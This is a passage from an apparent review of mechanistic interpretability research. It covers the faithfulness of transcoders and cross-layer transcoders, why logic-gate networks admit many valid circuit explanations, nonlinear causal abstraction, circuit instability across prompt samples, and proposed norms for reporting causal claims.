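The most serious objection is that a replacement model can produce the right activations in the wrong way. Ameisen and colleagues use "mechanistic faithfulness" to mean that it computes them by the same method as the original, which is a stricter standard than circuit faithfulness. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) demonstrates the problem using a network that takes the absolute value of each number in a list. A transcoder trained on random lists learned the correct method, which treats each number separately. Olah then made 5% of the training examples the same list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder developed a feature that recognised this list and produced the whole answer at once. The original network has no such feature, but it lowers the transcoder's sparsity penalty because one active feature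 replaces three.

A small change to one input shows the difference. Suppose the memorising feature adds x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2 to each of the first three outputs whenever that sum is positive. On the repeated list, all three outputs are correctly 1. Raising x₁ to 1.1 raises all three outputs to 1.1, whereas in the original network it raises only the first.

Olah proposes training transcoders to match these responses as well as the outputs. This largely removed the memorising feature in his example. He warns that the work is preliminary and that a perfect match may not be desirable in a real model, where superposition blurs the responses. He also partly defends transcoders because they must match the original after every layer, which limits how far their methods can diverge, just as two sorting programs whose memory is identical after every step are probably the same program.

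That defence is weaker for cross-layer transcoders, because their features can write directly to later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, an ICML 2026 paper, tests them on a two-layer network with hand-set weights. The network takes four inputs, a, b, c and d, each −1 or 1, and computes whether a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer checks each pair, and the second checks that both results are positive.

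According to the team's LessWrong post, the transcoder reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly but used no features in the second layer. Its eight active features, all in the first layer, worked as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. The sparsity penalty encourages this because it depends on the length of a feature's combined output vector. One feature that writes with strength 1 to each of two layers counts as √2 (about 1.4), whereas two features that each write with strength 1 to one layer count as 2.

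One commenter objected that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and asked for an example. The team replied that two procedures can give the same answer on every input and still work differently inside, as repeated addition and the multiplication method taught at school do. In this network, setting the first layer's results to zero makes the final answer wrong, but a graph without a second step predicts no change, so the intervention shows that the graph is unfaithful.

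The team acknowledges that evidence from real language models is indirect, because nobody knows the true circuits. In GPT-2 small, the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while transcoders trained for each layer had similar numbers throughout. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contributions to the answer came from the first two layers of the cross-layer transcoder. Skipping would produce these patterns, but we would also expect them if the transcoder had correctly merged repeated features, as it was designed to do.

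The bias is towards leaving out steps, so it gives little reason to doubt the "Texas" step in the Dallas graph. It gives more reason to doubt the shortcut, which the transcoder could have produced. A graph with no intermediate step is therefore weak evidence that the model memorised its answer.

### Open tools and newer transcoders

Researchers outside Anthropic can run the method on models with public weights, using a library released with *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025). The library computes attribution graphs and performs interventions, and the website Neuronpedia provides an interface to it. Anthropic says two of its research fellows developed the library with mentors from the original team.

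The library needs a trained transcoder, and training one takes the most computation. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100 graphics processor, and 5 million features for the 9B version about 3,844 hours. *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides open software for training cross-layer transcoders. Jin and Harrasse report that it can train 1.5 million features for Llama 3.2 1B on eight processors. Grouping the features takes a lot of human labour, and *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) presents a clustering method meant to reduce this work.

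Other researchers have extended the approach to images. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) traces circuits in Gemma-3-4b-it, using a separate transcoder for each layer. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaces all 32 MLP layers of the image generator FLUX.1 [schnell] without error terms, and reports that the images remained qualitatively the same.

*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) improves the transcoder by having the layers share one limit on the number of active features. Its main measure is the replacement score, the share of influence on the answer that comes from the prompt's tokens instead of from error terms. With 360 active features per token, the score rose from 0.577 to 0.617 on 100 prompts. A higher score means error terms account for less of the computation, but the score doesn't measure whether the features interact as they do in the original model. The transcoder that skipped the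 second layer of the hand-built network made no errors, so it would have received a perfect score.

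## Small networks with many valid explanations

The transcoder that skipped a layer gave all the right outputs by the wrong method. The team that tested it could tell because they had set the network's weights by hand. Nobody knows the right method for an ordinary trained network, but if the network is small enough, one can list every possible explanation and count how many pass the usual tests. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that passes. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this count for networks that compute simple logical functions in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, and nearly always found that more than one explanation passed, sometimes hundreds of thousands.

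The main example is a network that learned XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each. A full explanation specifies an algorithm and the neurons that carry out each step.

### Two formulas for XOR

"Exactly one" can mean "at least one, but not both", or it can mean "A without B, or B without A".

| A | B | At least one | Not both | A without B | B without A | XOR |
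|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One formula joins "at least one" and "not both" with an AND gate. The other joins "A without B" and "B without A" with an OR gate. Both give the right answer for every input, so only the network's internal activations could show which one it uses.

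### Starting from the circuit

Wang and colleagues found their circuit in GPT-2 first and interpreted its parts as they went. Méloux and colleagues applied this strategy exhaustively to the XOR network. They ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that gave the right answer every time. They then worked through each of these circuits from input to output, looking for logic gates whose values matched each neuron's activations. The 85 circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of about 536 each.

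A neuron in a second XOR network shows how this can happen. Its activation falls as more inputs are 1, and the analyst has to choose a cut-off above which the neuron counts as "1".

| Inputs that are 1 | Activation | Cut-off at −0.003 | Cut-off at 0.321 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | above 0.321 | 1 | 1 |
| One | between the two cut-offs | 1 | 0 |
| Both | below −0.003 | 0 | 0 |

The neuron is a "not both" gate with the lower cut-off and a "neither" gate with the higher one. It seems to count how many inputs are 1, and a gate with two values can't represent a count of 0, 1 or 2. Some of the ambiguity therefore comes from accepting only logic gates as interpretations. The number of circuits is also inflated because the search didn't require them to be minimal, so the total can include both a working circuit and the same circuit with a spare connection.

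### Starting from the algorithm

The other strategy, which relies on causal abstraction, is to propose an algorithm and then look for it in the network. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if we can map the network's activations to the algorithm's variables so that changing the activations mapped to a variable affects the output in the same way as changing that variable in the algorithm.

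Researchers usually test this with interchange interventions, which apply activation patching to both the network and the algorithm. They run the network on one input, the base, but replace the activations of the neurons thought to carry a variable with those from another input, the source. They then run the algorithm on the base with that variable set to its value from the source, and check whether the two outputs match.

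Replacing the carry in 17 + 25 with the one from 30 + 47 was an interchange intervention. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of all base and source pairs for which the outputs match. XOR has four possible inputs, so each variable has 16 pairs.

The test can require an output that the network gives for neither input alone. Suppose the base is (0, 0), the source is (1, 1), and we transfer the value of "at least one". XOR is 0 for both inputs. After the transfer, the base has "at least one" = 1 from the source and "not both" = 1 of its own, so the formula gives 1. If certain neurons carry "at least one", transferring their activations must therefore make the network output 1.

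Méloux and colleagues tested the two formulas above on the first XOR network, and both had mappings with perfect accuracy. For the second network, they went through all 56 formulas within a depth limit.

| What they counted | First XOR network | Second XOR network |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits that reproduce the behaviour | 85 | 59 |
| Consistent readings of those circuits | 45,543 | 114,230 |
| Formulas with a perfect mapping | 2 of 2 tried | 4 of 56 |
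| Perfect mappings | 159 | 12 |

The four formulas in the second network are all versions of "at least one, but not both". One reverses the labels 0 and 1 on the same neurons, and two add a redundant check. None of them is "A without B, or B without A". The interchange test therefore came close to identifying one algorithm in that network, but it didn't identify the algorithm's location, since either of two neurons could carry "at least one". In the first network, two clearly different algorithms passed the test.

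Méloux and colleagues trained networks on a single logic gate and widened the two hidden layers from two neurons each to five. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one reading of one circuit. However, the counts fell as a network had to compute more gates at once, up to four. Language models do many things with the same components, so these counts can't simply be extrapolated to them.

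They also tried a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 working circuits. Each of these, joined to the intact earlier layers, makes a working circuit for the whole network.

### When the mapping does the computing

In these experiments, each variable corresponded to particular neurons. Real networks often spread a variable over many neurons, so methods such as distributed alignment search first transform the activations and then swap some of the new coordinates. The transformation is usually linear, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require that. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if any transformation is allowed, almost any network can be matched to almost any algorithm that gives the same outputs.

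The proof's two main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations in each layer, and that the later layers can produce every possible output from some set of activations. A flexible transformation can then identify the input from the activations, compute the algorithm's variable, and store the result in one coordinate. When the experimenter swaps that coordinate, the reverse transformation can choose activations that make the later layers produce the algorithm's answer. The match is perfect, but the transformation performs the computation that the algorithm was supposed to explain in the network.

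Sutter and colleagues found the same problem in practice. They reached 100% interchange accuracy on the Mary-and-John task using Pythia language models with random weights. They could also match the task's algorithm to the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do the task. An earlier study had found that an algorithm fitted a network's first layer better than its later ones, but this difference disappeared when Sutter and colleagues used more flexible transformations.

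Allowing only linear transformations avoids the trivial matches, as Sutter and colleagues accept. But they cite growing evidence that networks encode some information nonlinearly, which a linear search could miss. The restriction also does not guarantee a unique answer, since the 159 mappings in the XOR network assigned variables directly to neurons, without any such transformation.

Another reply is that a mapping should generalise to inputs not used to fit it. This test would rule out a transformation that had memorised its examples, but not one that had learned the task. A transformation that can compute "not both" from A and B will find that variable in any layer that preserves A and B, including on new inputs. Untrained networks are a better control, because if a transformation succeeds equally well on them, its success is not evidence about what training produced. Sutter and colleagues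 also found that the transformation needed for a perfect match became simpler as training progressed. The mapping's complexity may therefore be informative, though they know of no principled way to weigh it against accuracy.

### Circuits as statistical estimates

Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, but researchers can repeat a search under slightly different conditions and compare the results. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample. Let S(e, x, x′) be the effect of corrupting connection e on a normal prompt x, using activations from a corrupted prompt x′. The quantity of interest is

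μ(e) = average of S(e, x, x′) over all the prompt pairs that represent the task.

Researchers estimate this average from a limited set of pairs, then use a rule, such as a cut-off, to decide which connections belong to the circuit. A small error in the estimate can put a connection on the wrong side of the cut-off.

In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half its mean when measured by exact patching. With EAP, the gradient-based estimate, it often exceeded the mean. Averaging over prompts reduces the error this variation causes. If the standard deviation is half the mean, 100 independent prompts give an average with a standard error of 5% of the mean. This variation matters most for connections near the cut-off.

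The team then searched for circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, mainly with EAP-IG. The models' tasks were the Mary-and-John task, matching verbs to their subjects, and naming a year later than the one in the prompt. The team measured the overlap between circuits as Sprengel and Velten did for gene networks, so 1 means identical circuits and 0 means no shared connections.

| What changed between searches | Average overlap | Prompts on which circuit and model disagree |
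|---|---|---|
| Prompts resampled from the same set | 0.56 | 44% |
| New sets of similar prompts | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

At an overlap of 0.56, two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72. Surprisingly, resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than using new ones, possibly because resampling draws with replacement, so each sample repeats some prompts and leaves out about 37% of them. The rows also aren't strictly comparable, because the team didn't paraphrase the verb task.

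The search settings also mattered. For the year task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, six of seven combinations of settings produced circuits that disagreed with the model on 19% or 20% of prompts. Two of these circuits, with 10 and 28 connections, shared only three. This is good evidence that circuits with very different connections can perform equally well. The results for the Mary-and-John task are less informative. All seven circuits had 12 connections or fewer and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so none of them explained the behaviour, and it is less surprising that they were unstable.

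The circuits also changed when the team corrupted prompts by adding different amounts of random noise to the tokens' vectors. Changing the amount of noise changes the question the experiment tests, so there is no reason to expect identical circuits.

Méloux and colleagues distinguish this instability from non-identifiability. Some of the instability may come from small samples or approximate methods, and better estimates would remove that part. But if two circuits explain the behaviour equally well, we can't choose between them however much data we collect.

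### Different circuits, same mechanism

Two circuits with different connections may still perform the same computation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a copying task. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five again, and the model has to predict the target. The team divided words into four bands by how common they are in the training data, and added a fifth condition that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

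Circuits for the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits for different bands. In the largest model, the averages were 0.385 and 0.366. The gap was small but statistically reliable in every model, which might suggest that the models use special machinery for rare words. Three further tests point the other way:

- The team took the connections common to all five conditions and added those specific to one band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and by 73 on the others.
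- In all but the smallest model, connections found in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover almost all of the full circuits' accuracy.
- When the team transferred activations between prompts from different bands, the same four models gave the source prompt's target at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as with prompts from the same band.

They also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. Their tests detected the difference in these models, so the negative result for word frequency isn't just a failure of the method.

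The circuits transferred only partially: in the largest model, those found on rarer words scored 92% on common words, but those found on common words scored only 72% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to size, since the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the connections in the circuits for common words. Copying follows the same rule for every word, so we would expect a shared mechanism. More varied tasks could give a different result.

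The test researchers use to evaluate a circuit can hide such differences. One common, lenient test keeps every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, including connections that the search rejected. In the largest model, the connections common to all five conditions scored 85 percentage points higher on this test than on one that kept only those connections.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because a single faithful circuit can combine several mechanisms, as Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) show in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B addition problems and questions about which object is in which box. They then searched for circuits on each task separately and on an equal mixture of the two.

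| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Of the connections in the last row's circuit, 15% were shared with only the addition circuit, 55% with only the boxes circuit, 28% with both, and 2% with neither. A researcher who saw only that row might miss this overlap and conclude that the model has one mechanism for both tasks.

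Something similar may happen within a task. Rai and colleagues created variants of tasks that differed in wording, complexity or subject matter, and tested whether the circuit found for each variant worked on the other variant's prompts. Across 136 pairs of variants in three models, both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. For example, a circuit that Qwen2.5-7B used to recall the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that question, but 0.27 on questions about the eighth object.

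Circuit size can't explain the one-way results here, because every circuit contained 5% of the model's connections. But a failed transfer doesn't prove that the mechanisms are separate. Even if the model uses the same algorithm for two variants, a search for a circuit of fixed size may drop connections that matter little for one variant and more for the other.

In both studies, the overlap between two circuits' connections was a poor guide to whether they worked on each other's prompts. Testing them on those prompts is much more informative. In Rai and colleagues' data, the median overlap was 0.45 when neither circuit transferred and about 0.55 otherwise. Bayat Makou and colleagues' circuits for different bands overlapped even less in the largest model, yet mostly worked on each other's prompts.

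Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by which connections matter for each, then searching for a circuit in each group. The method perfectly separated prompts from different tasks. In four of the seven pairs of variants where neither circuit transferred, it produced circuits that clearly specialised in one variant or the other, compared with two of the seven with a random split. For the remaining pairs, it wasn't consistently better than a random split.

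### What a study should report

Joshi and colleagues recommend that any causal claim about a network should state the quantity estimated, the interventions allowed, and the set of explanations that the evidence can't tell apart. They call these the estimand, the intervention class and the equivalence class. The last is similar to the interventional equivalence class of graphs. For the Mary-and-John circuit, such a statement might read:

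- **Quantity estimated:** the average logit difference when only the circuit's 26 heads run normally.
- **Interventions allowed:** replacing the outputs of whole heads with their averages over ABC prompts.
- **Explanations left standing:** every other set of heads that does as well, including the 13-head circuit, which was closer to the full model.

The third item makes it hard to write "the circuit" without qualification. Joshi and colleagues also examined 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence supports. This figure depends on treating verbs such as "encodes" as strong causal claims, though they concede that such wording may just be the field's usual way of writing.

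Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, borrow a norm from economics. They want papers to state whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that identifies it, list the assumptions, test at least one of them, and explain how the conclusion would change if the assumptions failed. Activation patching, for instance, assumes that the chosen components cover all the relevant causal pathways and that patching doesn't activate a pathway that is normally dormant. A high faithfulness score doesn't show that either assumption holds.

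Lin and Liu report that none of 30 papers had a section devoted to identification assumptions. But the two people who coded the papers saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they couldn't check the main texts for such a section. They agreed on only 57% of papers when judging how fully the papers disclosed their assumptions. In an audit of ten papers, one person consulted the main texts and also found no dedicated section, although six papers partly discussed their assumptions.

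Some of the coding is debatable. The smaller audit records no test by Wang and colleagues that could have refuted their claim, but they searched for sets of heads on which their circuit would fail, found some, and reported the failure. Such a search is close to what Lin and Liu ask for.

The 2026 proposal by Méloux and colleagues is easier to check. They recommend repeating the search on at least 100 resampled sets of prompts and reporting the average overlap between the circuits. They tentatively suggest a minimum overlap of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable. Two circuits of 100 connections each would have to share about 89 to reach that score. Since very different circuits can perform the same computation, a low score is more a reason for caution about individual connections than about the mechanism.

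### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Many researchers would accept an explanation that lets them predict and control a network, even if other explanations would also work. Méloux and colleagues (2025) take this view seriously. They recall a dispute over distributed alignment search. Critics warned that the method's interventions could activate dormant pathways and so misrepresent the network's mechanism. Defenders replied, in part, that the resulting explanations still allowed prediction and control. In physics, too, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions.

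The XOR network supports this view up to a point. To make it compute "A or B" instead, we can hold "not both" at 1 in the first formula, so that "at least one" decides the output. If the mapping is perfect, clamping the corresponding neurons to activations that stand for 1 will have this effect, even if the second formula also fits the network. The two explanations correctly predict the effects of different interventions, and they conflict only if someone claims that one is the network's only algorithm.

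Nanda and colleagues took a similar position in 2025, proposing to judge interpretability by success on well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues object that success on one task is evidence about another only if it rules out explanations that would work on the first and fail on the second. Their example is classifiers built on sparse-autoencoder features that failed when the data changed. They accept that how unique an explanation must be depends on its use. Steering a model may only require finding a group of dimensions that contains the concept, while editing a particular piece of knowledge may require isolating its individual elements. Removing a behaviour altogether requires finding every route to it, as with the OR gates in GPT-2.
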